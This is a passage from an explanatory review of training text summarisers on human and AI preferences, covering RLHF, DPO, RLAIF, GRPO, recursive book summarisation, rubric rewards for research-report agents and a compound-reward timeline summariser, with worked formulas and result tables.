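Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length mattered more in the comparison with the supervised model of the same size, where it explained about a third of the gap. Most of the improvement remained, but the adjustment applied to overall preferences and not to the separate ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain in coverage came from better choices of what to include rather than from extra words.

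### From Reddit posts to news

The team also had the policies trained on Reddit posts summarise CNN/DailyMail news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summaries of news articles | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter policy, preferences on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
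| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger supervised model, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy performed nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on reference summaries of news articles, though its summaries were little more than half as long. It had apparently learned something about summarising in general from the comparisons. But copying an article's first three sentences was still the best method in the table.

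OpenAI concludes that the policy's news summaries would be rated above the references if both were the same length. Among the policy's summaries, ratings were 0.87 higher on average for every 100 extra characters. Extending this trend to the references' 314 characters predicts a rating of about 6.5, above every system in the table. But the lengths of the policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 314 is more than four standard deviations above their average. Any claim that the policy could have written good summaries of that length is therefore a guess.

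To explain the weak references, Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references had originally been "highlights" on a news site, where readers would already have seen the headline.

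### A learned reward against ROUGE

There would be little reason to pay for human comparisons if optimising for ROUGE produced equally good summaries. The team compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on the comparisons, using best-of-N. In this method, a supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no policy training, and a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the score measures.

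They tried values of N up to 2,048, with ROUGE and with three reward models. Summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller N, and at a much lower rate of human preference, than those selected by any of the reward models. Since the same supervised model wrote all the candidates, the difference must come from the score used to select them. This comparison is therefore cleaner evidence than Böhm and colleagues' extractive test, which compared different summarisers. In the main experiment, the policies trained on preferences had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, though labellers preferred the policies' summaries.

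### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days) and needed four large networks: the policy, the original supervised model, the reward model and the value function. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

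Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the drift penalty gives each summary the probability

p = q × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

where q is again the original model's probability, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that source add up to 1. Z is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible summary. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

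r = β × ln(p ÷ q) + β × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same source. Z is the same for both summaries, so it cancels, leaving a loss that depends only on the policy and the original model:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) − β × ln(p₂ ÷ q₂))

Subscript 1 marks the summary the labeller preferred, and subscript 2 marks the other one. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the preferred summary three times as likely as before and the other summary half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.69, a difference of 1.79. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.90, so the policy in effect predicts that a labeller will choose the preferred summary 71% of the time, and the loss is 0.34. Further training lowers the loss by widening this difference, in steps that shrink as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output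 could degenerate without this shrinking.

DPO was used to train a language model of about 6 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

People also compared the two policies directly, and preferred DPO's summary in 58% of 272 judgements (95% confidence interval about 52% to 64%). The policy GPT-4 favoured in the same comparison depended on the wording of the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important information, and 54% of the time when the question also mentioned conciseness.

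The PPO policy may have been a weak baseline. People preferred its summaries to those of the supervised model it started from only 57% of the time. In a later experiment at Google, reinforcement learning from the same human preferences reached 73%, though with a different model and algorithm. DPO's clearest advantage is that it is simpler and needs less compute.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the summaries that labellers preferred. It was not much better than the supervised model it started from. A preferred summary may still be mediocre, and a model trained only to imitate it doesn't learn what to avoid from the rejected one.

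### Preferences from a language model

DPO still needs comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested whether a language model could supply them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google showed PaLM 2, the company's main language model at the time, a Reddit post and two summaries, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing the better summary. Its choice depended partly on the order of the summaries, so they asked twice, swapping the order, and averaged the probabilities it gave each summary.

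These averages were the labels. If PaLM 2 gave the first summary a 60% chance of being better, the reward model learned to predict 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Training on a human label of "first" or "second" would have kept widening the gap.

| Comparison, judged by people | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences, against the supervised model | 73% |
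| Trained on AI preferences, against the supervised model | 71% |
| Trained on AI preferences, against trained on human preferences | 50% |
| AI preferences from a labeller as small as the policy, against the supervised model | 68% |
| Small AI labeller scoring summaries directly, against the supervised model | 74% |

The difference between 73% and 71% was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no further improvement.

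In the last row, the small language model rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training, replacing a separate reward model. The reward was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. Lee and colleagues suggest that this worked well because a separate reward model loses information and becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes.

PaLM 2's choices matched human preferences 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77% agreement among people in the original project, but they tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human labeller was confident. People would probably agree more often on those pairs too, so the figures don't show that PaLM 2 was as reliable as a person.

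Labels that match human preferences more closely seem to train better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their AI labels matched people's choices, and the one with the closer match had a significantly higher win rate. But the small labeller matched human preferences only 63% of the time, and the policy trained on its labels still did almost as well as the one trained on the large labeller's. Random errors may partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a language model that labels every pair could repeat the same systematic error throughout the data, and that would not cancel out.

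Lee and colleagues noticed some differences between the two policies' summaries. One summary from the policy trained on human preferences gave the writer's age as 20, which the post never mentioned. The policy trained on AI preferences sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when people ranked 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant.

### Rewards since 2025

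Recent summarisers often learn with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function from PPO. The policy writes several summaries of the same source, and each summary's advantage determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four summaries have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the last summary more likely and the first less likely. Adding 100 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward model because its scores have no fixed zero point. However, rewards of 1.99, 2, 2 and 2.01 produce the same four advantages, so training may respond strongly to noise when the summaries are nearly equal.

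GRPO works with any numerical reward, and several recent systems calculate one without asking people to compare summaries. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise the history of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. A second model, which stays fixed, tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history using the summary. A language model then compares the reconstruction with the original text and scores its recall (how much of the original it recovered) and its precision (how much of the reconstruction is correct). The reward also accounts for length, because otherwise the policy could keep almost all of the history.

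This reward tests a summary's usefulness by whether another model can recover the original from it. Recall resembles coverage, and a false statement in the summary should lower precision. The reward does not measure whether a person would enjoy reading the summary, but that matters less when the reader is another program.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also uses GRPO to summarise clusters of documents, with a weighted sum of one reward for matching the sources' topics and another for length. Like the word-overlap reward that Chang and colleagues tested on chatbot answers, these rewards use criteria that developers set in advance instead of inferring from people's choices.

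### The Norwegian news summariser

Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *NorwAI's Large Language Models*, describe a Norwegian news summariser as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but nobody compared summaries to train its reward model. NorwAI, a Norwegian research centre, trained it on a machine-translated version of CNN/DailyMail. The reward was the cosine similarity between the policy's summary and the reference, both encoded with NorBERT, a Norwegian version of BERT.

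The only human contribution to this reward is the reference summary, and other summaries are scored by their similarity to it. A summary that is clearer or more complete than the reference loses reward for being different, so the policy isn't rewarded for improving on the reference. If the reference omits a key point or adds a fact from outside the article, as some CNN/DailyMail references do, summaries with the same fault score higher. A human preference shows which of two texts a reader found better, and the better one may be unlike anything in the training data.

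Similarity of encodings has an advantage over ROUGE because it can detect the same meaning in different words. But in Böhm and colleagues' tests on the English version of the collection, a similar measure predicted human ratings only slightly better than ROUGE-1 and much worse than their learned reward.

Training raised the summariser's ROUGE-1 score from 20.3 to 23.0 and its BLEU score from 2.6 to 5.4. MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing, rose from 0.6 to 21.0. Gulla and colleagues conclude that the summaries became closer to the references in wording and length. Because training rewarded this similarity, the scores are weak evidence that readers would like the summaries more.

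They also report a reader test of a different model, which was much larger and had learned to follow written instructions. The media company Schibsted had evaluators rate summaries of 51 Norwegian news articles without knowing who or what had written them. This model, from NorwAI, had the highest average rating, ahead of GPT-4 and professional journalists. Gulla and colleagues do not describe using the similarity reward to train it.

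## Can human preferences train summarisers for books and large document sets?

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute or two and then judge how well a summary covers it. With longer sources, reading takes up almost all of the labeller's time. The estimates below assume a reading speed of 180 words a minute. The last column gives the total reading time for 64,832 comparisons, the number Stiennon and colleagues collected, assuming each comparison uses a different source.

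| Source | Assumed length | Time to read it once | Reading for 64,832 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post | 300 words | 1.7 minutes | 1,800 hours |
| Cluster of ten news articles | 7,500 words | 42 minutes | 45,000 hours |
| Book | 100,000 words | 9.3 hours | 600,000 hours |

Labellers can save time by making several comparisons for each source, but even with ten per book, the reading would take 60,000 hours. They can also judge summaries without reading the sources, as Gao and colleagues' participants did, but then they are unlikely to notice an important fact that both summaries leave out.

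### Summarising a book in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split each book into parts short enough for people to judge. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that OpenAI chose this task because methods for making AI follow human intentions must also work where outputs are difficult or slow for people to evaluate.

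The method has four steps:

1. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks. An average book yields about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins the summaries of 10 to 13 consecutive passages, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries.
4. The process repeats with groups of up to eight summaries until only one is left, usually after two more rounds.

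At every step, the model also receives its summaries of earlier parts of the book, so that it can follow the story.

A single version of GPT-3 did all the summarising. Training followed the method Stiennon and colleagues had used for Reddit posts, except that labellers wrote the summaries the model first imitated. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was the model's own earlier summaries, so labellers did not have to read the whole book.

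Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took less than two minutes on average, including reading. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on their roughly 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

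They also tested whether labellers should spend their time comparing summaries or writing them, which the Reddit project had left open. On passages from the beginnings of books, a policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 written summaries. A policy trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 written summaries. Labellers also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Comparisons were therefore the better use of their time, but only once the model had learned the basics from written summaries.

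### How good were the book summaries?

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's. At the largest model size, training on comparisons clearly produced better summaries than imitation alone. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, compared with 72% for Reddit posts, perhaps because the book summaries came from models of very different quality.

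Many of the summaries read like lists of events instead of a connected story. Labellers' most serious complaint was that the model mixed up characters, attributing one's actions to another. It also left out central parts of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency.

Some errors came directly from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Splitting can also hide a theme that develops through many small details, because each detail may be too minor to include in its passage's summary.

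Whole-book summaries were rated well below the summaries from any single step, because mistakes at one level passed into the next. More training on the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, up to the first combined summary, did about as well as one trained on all levels. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why, but found that labellers agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries.

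The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, too few to read a book in one go. Newer models can read a whole book. For example, a judge model in a 2026 experiment, described below, could take 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a 100,000-word book. Models therefore have less need for books to be split than they did in 2021, but people still take as long to read one.

### Human comparisons of multi-document summaries

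Few researchers have trained an abstractive multi-document summariser on human comparisons of multi-document summaries. The clearest example is *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Nath, Siledar and colleagues, 2024), which summarises customer reviews of products. Experts from an online retailer received a product's reviews and two summaries, and chose the better summary. Reviews are usually short, so the experts could realistically read all of them.

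Because the researchers collected only 940 human comparisons, they used a language model, Mistral-7B, to score each summary against the reviews on seven qualities, such as coverage of product features and absence of invented content. A small neural network then learned from the comparisons how much each quality mattered and combined the seven scores into one reward.

Three experts ranked the resulting summaries on a standard set of 32 products and preferred them to those of the previous best system 68% of the time. It is less clear how much the 940 comparisons contributed. On a revised version of this test set, the ROUGE-L score was 19.2 with the learned reward and 18.8 with a plain average of the seven scores, which needs no comparisons, and the ROUGE-1 scores were practically equal. The experts did, however, prefer the summaries trained with the learned reward.

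A cheaper option is to reuse a reward model fitted to human preferences on other tasks. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* included one as a comparison on Multi-News, a dataset with an average of 2.7 news articles per summary. Training with this reward raised the summariser's ROUGE-1 from 27.2 to 33.1 but slightly lowered its ROUGE-2, from 7.3 to 7.0. A reward for covering the sources' topics produced a ROUGE-1 of 39.6 and a ROUGE-2 of 11.0.

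This result shows the weakness of one small, general-purpose reward model, but is little evidence of what comparisons of multi-document summaries could achieve. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 instead of human readers as a judge, because they considered extensive manual evaluation too much work with several documents per summary, and it judged only other pairs of systems. On 64 of 100 clusters, GPT-4.1 preferred the topic-trained summaries to those of a model that imitated reference summaries. This fell to 57 when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

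### Rewards for cited reports

Deep research agents are programs that take a question, find their own document set, and write a long report with citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train them with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A language model marks each report against the rubric, and the weighted total is the reward.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, took both the criteria and the marks from prompted models. GPT-4.1 searched for each question and wrote criteria based on the results. During training, it added criteria that separated the policy's better reports from its worse ones. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each report a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The rubric score was

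score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has two desirable features with weights 5 and 3, and a fault with weight −2. A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and contains the fault scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.56.

Reinforcement learning raised the system's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, and Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model, scored 50.0. The lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8 without one benchmark that gives credit for citations, which Tongyi did not provide. People had written or checked the benchmarks' criteria, but Shao and colleagues do not report readers' choices between reports.

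The criteria also worked better when the model writing them had seen some sources. In a shorter experiment, the system's average score rose from 54.7 to different levels depending on the training: 54.8 with one general prompt for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search. The differences are small but in the expected direction, since a judge can't detect an omission without information about what the report should have included.

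### Learning the criteria from experts

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used human comparisons instead. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree judged 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three judging each pair. The team then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question. The main part of the model's reward was +1 if scoring the reports with its rubric ranked the one the judges preferred higher, and −1 if not. A prompted model also rated the rubrics.

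The team then trained the same report writer with different kinds of rubric. The writer took a research question and could search for documents over up to ten rounds. The table shows how often each kind of rubric agreed with the experts on new pairs, and how the resulting reports scored on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions.

| Rubrics used in training | Agreement with experts | Report score |
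|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model that imitated GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Written by the model trained on expert comparisons | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The learned rubrics brought a much larger gain than the others, and the final score was close to the 49.7 of Google's Gemini Deep Research. But scores did not rise steadily with agreement. The general rubric and GPT-5's rubrics were 12 points apart in agreement, yet the reports' scores differed by only half a point. The next five points of agreement came with a gain of almost six, so something besides agreement may have contributed. The final scores also came from a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so people supplied the training signal but did not judge the resulting reports.

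Lv and colleagues note that two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time, and treat this as a practical limit on how well any rubric could predict their choices. That is correct if experts disagreed only on pairs where neither option was better. If the disagreements were independent mistakes, as in the earlier calculation for Reddit labellers, a perfect rubric would match the majority of three experts on about 92% of pairs, which would leave much more room for improvement.

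The experts received the question and the two reports, but no sources to read first. They were asked to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and judged completeness by what a knowledgeable reader would expect. Comparing reports this way saves time, but an expert may easily miss a fact that appears in the sources and in neither report.

Ordinary users seem to have a similar problem with citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In an extended Bradley–Terry model, supporting citations were associated with winning votes (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). These correlations don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes, but a reward model fitted to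 such votes could learn to score citations highly whether or not they support the claims.

Other recent systems use only prompted judges. In *O-Researcher* (2026), a language model scores reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they follow instructions, and this score makes up 60% of the reward. The reports became steadily longer during training.

There seems to be little or no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a summariser on comparisons by people who have read the whole document set. Lv and colleagues have thousands of human comparisons, but without a shared set of sources. The 2024 work on product reviews has the sources but only 940 comparisons. It is therefore unknown whether large-scale human feedback would improve summaries of ten long articles as much as it improved summaries of Reddit posts.

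### Can judging the parts replace judging the whole?

Splitting a cluster of news articles should be easier in one respect than splitting a novel. Each article is written to be understood on its own, so a summariser that works on one article at a time is less likely to misread it for lack of context. But a person who judges one article at a time cannot see where the articles repeat or disagree with each other.

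Summarising in stages can hide how many sources reported a fact. Suppose a system summarises ten articles in two groups of five and then combines the two summaries. A fact that all ten articles report will probably appear once in each group's summary, but a fact that only one article in each group reports may also appear once in each. If both do, the two summaries don't show the model or the labeller which fact had ten sources and which had two. The system could avoid this by recording the number of sources beside each fact, but labellers would have to reward it for keeping those numbers.

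Contradictions can disappear. Suppose an article in one group states that a policy will lower household costs, and an article in the other group states that it will raise them. If each round of summarising keeps each statement 70% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that both survive is 49% (0.7 × 0.7) after one round and 24% after two. When only one survives, every step may still look acceptable, because the labeller who judged the first group saw no contradiction and the labeller who judges the final step sees a summary that matches its input. Only someone who compares the final summary with the articles could find the mistake.

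Automatic metrics that check whether the source supports each sentence have a related weakness. When the researchers who trained the topic-guided summariser tried one, it sometimes scored reference summaries lower than machine-written ones that closely followed the first paragraph of a source. A sentence that combines facts from three articles is harder to match to any one passage than a copied sentence, so a reward based on this kind of metric could discourage the synthesis that multi-document summaries need.

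Rubrics divide the judgement by criterion instead of by passage, so they can include relations between sources. A criterion could be whether a report mentions that two studies disagree, provided that whoever writes the criterion has seen both studies. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts to prepare 47 questions about genetic diseases, and similarly checked whether each report contained a statement about how its sources relate to each other. This check can detect a report that treats every source separately, but a report could pass even if its statement is wrong.

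A language model can read all ten articles before judging, so reading time is no longer a problem, but accuracy still is. The open models that Hossain and Karmaker tested were poor at finding conflicts even between two texts, and a judge that misses a conflict can't reward a summary for reporting it.

Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers judge a summary against the original text, using the model's summaries of the parts as a guide and checking the source when those were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because of the model's short input limit and the extra work for labellers. For a cluster of ten articles, reading a 100-word summary of each would take less than six minutes, compared with 42 minutes for the full text. But if the summaries omitted a contradiction between articles, labellers would have no reason to look it up, so the guide would have to list conflicting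 statements separately.

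## Did these methods neglect keywords and fluency, and does rewarding both help?

A reader following a long news story may want a summary that covers particular terms, such as a drug or a court ruling, and is easy to read. A reward model fitted to overall preferences does not measure these qualities separately. In *Towards Abstractive Timeline Summarisation using Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Ye and Simpson (2022) therefore trained a summariser with a compound reward, a weighted sum of rewards that each measure a different quality.

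In the November 2023 version of their paper, Ye and Simpson write that earlier preference-trained systems "did not use a compound reward function to incorporate keywords and maintain language quality". They cite Böhm and colleagues' work on single documents, APRIL, and a paper on machine translation. They criticise the design of those systems but did not measure how well the systems covered keywords or how fluent their summaries were.

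### What did the earlier systems reward?

The criticism fits APRIL well. Gao and colleagues asked readers which summary contained more important information, so their answers were a poor measure of fluency. The reward model could not have learned much about fluency anyway, because its only input was which of 200 common word pairs a summary contained.

APRIL copies whole sentences, so most of its text is grammatical. But all three APRIL summaries that Gao and colleagues printed end with a stray fragment: "U.S. Army Sgt.", "You resign!" and "Happy birthday, Lennon." The Lennon summary also includes "Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, asked the crowd" without the question she asked. SPPI, the competing system, had the same problem, and its Lennon summary ends with "Surprised?" Such short fragments fit into the last few words of a 100-word limit, and neither system lost reward for including them.

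In the study with 12 readers, preferences depended little on fluency. All 12 preferred the Clarence Thomas summary to the broadcast schedules, even though it contains "But others see a different symbolism" twice in a row and ends mid-sentence with "But they hope Sens."

APRIL could learn about keywords only indirectly. If a reader keeps choosing summaries about Lennon's death, the word pairs in those summaries gain weight, but the reader cannot name a term. This was deliberate, because readers in Gao and colleagues' usability test had disliked marking word pairs.

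The criticism that these methods neglected fluency is less fair to Böhm and colleagues. They used ratings from workers who had judged mainly language, so their single reward probably measured fluency better than content. However, that reward never trained the part of ExtAbsRL that rewrote sentences. They had no reward for keywords.

OpenAI's summarisers, which the criticism does not mention, had something close to a fluency reward. Stiennon and colleagues' reward with its drift penalty can be rearranged as

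R = r(post, summary) + β × ln q − β × ln p

where p and q are again the summary's probabilities under the policy in training and the original supervised model. The middle term is higher for wording that the original model was likely to produce, and that model had learned from text written by people. With β = 0.05, if two summaries have the same p but q is e²⁰ times lower for one of them, that summary loses one point of reward. Labellers also found that training greatly improved general coverage, but a reader could not ask these systems for particular keywords either.

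### How the timeline summariser works

Ye and Simpson worked on timeline summarisation, which turns a collection of articles into a dated list of events. One of their examples covers the case of Conrad Murray, Michael Jackson's doctor, from Jackson's death in June 2009 to Murray's sentencing in November 2011. The system has four steps:

1. A language model encodes the first five sentences of each article, and a clustering program groups articles with similar encodings. Each group should correspond to one event.
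2. The program gives each cluster the date that its articles mention most often. It keeps the clusters whose dates appear most often in the whole collection.
3. BART, a language model already trained to summarise news, writes a short abstractive summary of each remaining cluster.
4. The program puts the summaries in date order.

Reinforcement learning adapts BART in the third step. First, people rank five candidate timelines for the topic. Each ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. There are 120 possible rankings, so one ranking carries at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information, while ten independent comparisons could carry up to 10 bits.

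A Gaussian process, as in Simpson and colleagues' system, then learns a score, f, from the pairs. It assumes that

probability that a person prefers A = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) ÷ √(2σ²))

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. With σ = 1 and a score gap of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people will prefer A, close to the 73% from the Bradley–Terry model.

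The user also supplies keywords. The compound reward combines the learned score and the keywords with three other rewards:

R₁ = w × (sum over keywords of the similarity between keyword and summary) + (1 − w) × f(summary)

R₂ = similarity between summary and source articles

R₃ = (α − GPT-2's loss on the summary) ÷ α

R₄ = 1 − (number of repeated tokens ÷ number of tokens)

R = γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + γ₃R₃ + γ₄R₄

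The similarities are cosine similarities between encodings. R₁ represents what the user wants, while R₂ keeps the summary close to the meaning of the articles.

R₃ is the fluency reward. GPT-2's loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token given the preceding ones, as it usually does for ordinary English. The constant α is the largest loss on a validation set. If α is 10 and a summary's loss is 4, R₃ is 0.6. R₄ penalises repetition, including harmless repetition of words such as "the".

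For each event cluster, BART generates 300 practice summaries, and training compares their rewards with a small value function's predictions, as in PPO. The published procedure also scores every unfinished summary, a step Gao and colleagues avoided.

### When repeating keywords pays

Ye and Simpson added R₂, R₃ and R₄ because they expected a policy trained only on R₁ to find shortcuts, such as repeating keywords. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a reader is following a flood and enters the keywords "dam" and "evacuation". The policy writes two summaries:

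- A: "Dam evacuation dam evacuation dam evacuation."
- B: "Engineers ordered an evacuation after cracks appeared in the dam."

The table gives plausible values for each reward.

| Quantity | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "dam" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to "evacuation" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Learned preference score, f | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| R₁ (preferences and keywords, w = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
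| R₂ (similarity to sources) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| R₃ (fluency) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| R₄ (lack of repetition) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Compound reward with equal weights of 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Summary A scores higher on R₁ because it consists entirely of keywords, which outweighs its low preference score. Under the compound reward, B scores much higher. Most of its lead comes from R₄, since four of A's six words are repeats. The fluency reward may do little to penalise this kind of text, because a language model soon gives high probability to a repeated pattern.

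The result depends on the weights. R₁ sums the similarities for all keywords, so it grows as keywords are added, while R₂, R₃ and R₄ cannot exceed 1. If the reader had entered ten keywords with the same similarities and nothing else changed, A's lead on R₁ would grow from 0.1 to 1.3. B leads by 1.07 on the other three rewards combined, so A would win even with equal weights. Ye and Simpson used ten keywords per topic in their experiments and chose the weights on one held-out timeline from each of three collections.

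### What the volunteers thought

Ten volunteers scored timelines from 0 to 10. Each read three timelines on each of four topics: one from an extractive system, one from BART without reinforcement learning, and one from BART trained on the compound reward.

| Quality | Extractive system | BART without reinforcement learning | BART with compound reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
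| Informativeness | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Topical coherence | 9.2 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Factual consistency | 8.3 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Overall | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The trained system scored highest overall, and its leads over the extractive system in legibility and overall quality were statistically significant. Only half of the 1.8-point overall lead came from training, and the rest came from replacing the extractive summariser with BART.

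Legibility seems to have mattered a lot to the volunteers. They gave untrained BART a higher overall mark than the extractive system, even though BART was worse on every listed quality except legibility. This supports Ye and Simpson's view that a summariser needs to write well, not just select the right content.

But the extractive system was easy to beat on legibility. In the Murray timeline, it copied web-page clutter such as "Last updated at 15:44 GMT Help" into its sentences. Removing this text first would have narrowed the gap without any reinforcement learning. The extractive system also stayed on topic better, perhaps because it chose sentences close to the centre of each cluster.

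The Murray example also shows that better language can come with worse content. The trained system's entry for the day of the verdict says only that the trial "has been taking place in Los Angeles". No other entry mentions the guilty verdict, although Murray's sentence appears at the end of the timeline. The extractive timeline reports the verdict twice in one entry, among page-update timestamps.

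### Which parts of the reward helped?

Ye and Simpson also trained the summariser with parts of the reward removed. They scored its output with a version of ROUGE that matches the dates in a timeline to those in a reference timeline, then compares the text for matching dates. Scores are low because many dates do not match. The Timeline17 and Crisis datasets contain news stories, and Entities contains timelines of celebrities' lives.

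| System | Timeline17 | Crisis | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive system | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| BART, full compound reward | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| BART, no preferences or keywords (R₁) | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| BART, no similarity to sources (R₂) | 0.073 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| BART, no fluency or repetition rewards (R₃ and R₄) | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| BART, no reinforcement learning | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

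Removing the two language rewards hurt results most on all three collections. On Timeline17 and Entities, training with any part of the reward missing was worse than no training. This fits the concern about shortcuts, since training may worsen a quality that the reward omits in order to improve the others. But on Crisis, every incomplete reward was slightly better than no training.

These scores measure word overlap, so they are only indirect evidence about fluency. Summaries that become odd or repetitive will probably share fewer words with the reference, but so can summaries that are just worded differently. The volunteers did not rate any of the incomplete versions, so it is unknown how much the language rewards contributed to the rise in legibility from 6.7 to 7.9.

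Better dates may have helped the full system too. Its new clustering method raised the accuracy of the selected dates on Timeline17 from 0.407 to 0.490. But the extractive summariser's score fell from 0.082 to 0.078 with the new clusters, so better dates alone do not explain the result.

The contribution of keywords is even less certain. The row without R₁ omits both keywords and learned preferences, so the drop from 0.085 to 0.077 on Timeline17 could come from either. Ye and Simpson also took the keywords from the reference timelines used for scoring, choosing the ten terms per topic with the highest TF-IDF scores, a measure that favours words common in one text but rare in others. If a reference timeline often mentions the anaesthetic propofol, for example, "propofol" may become a keyword, and a summary that includes it will overlap more with that reference. The extractive system and untrained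 BART did not have these keywords.

The evaluation also did not measure keyword coverage directly. Informativeness is related to it, but the volunteers had not chosen the keywords. A better test would give two readers different keywords for the same articles and check whether each reader's timeline covers their own keywords more fully than the other reader's.

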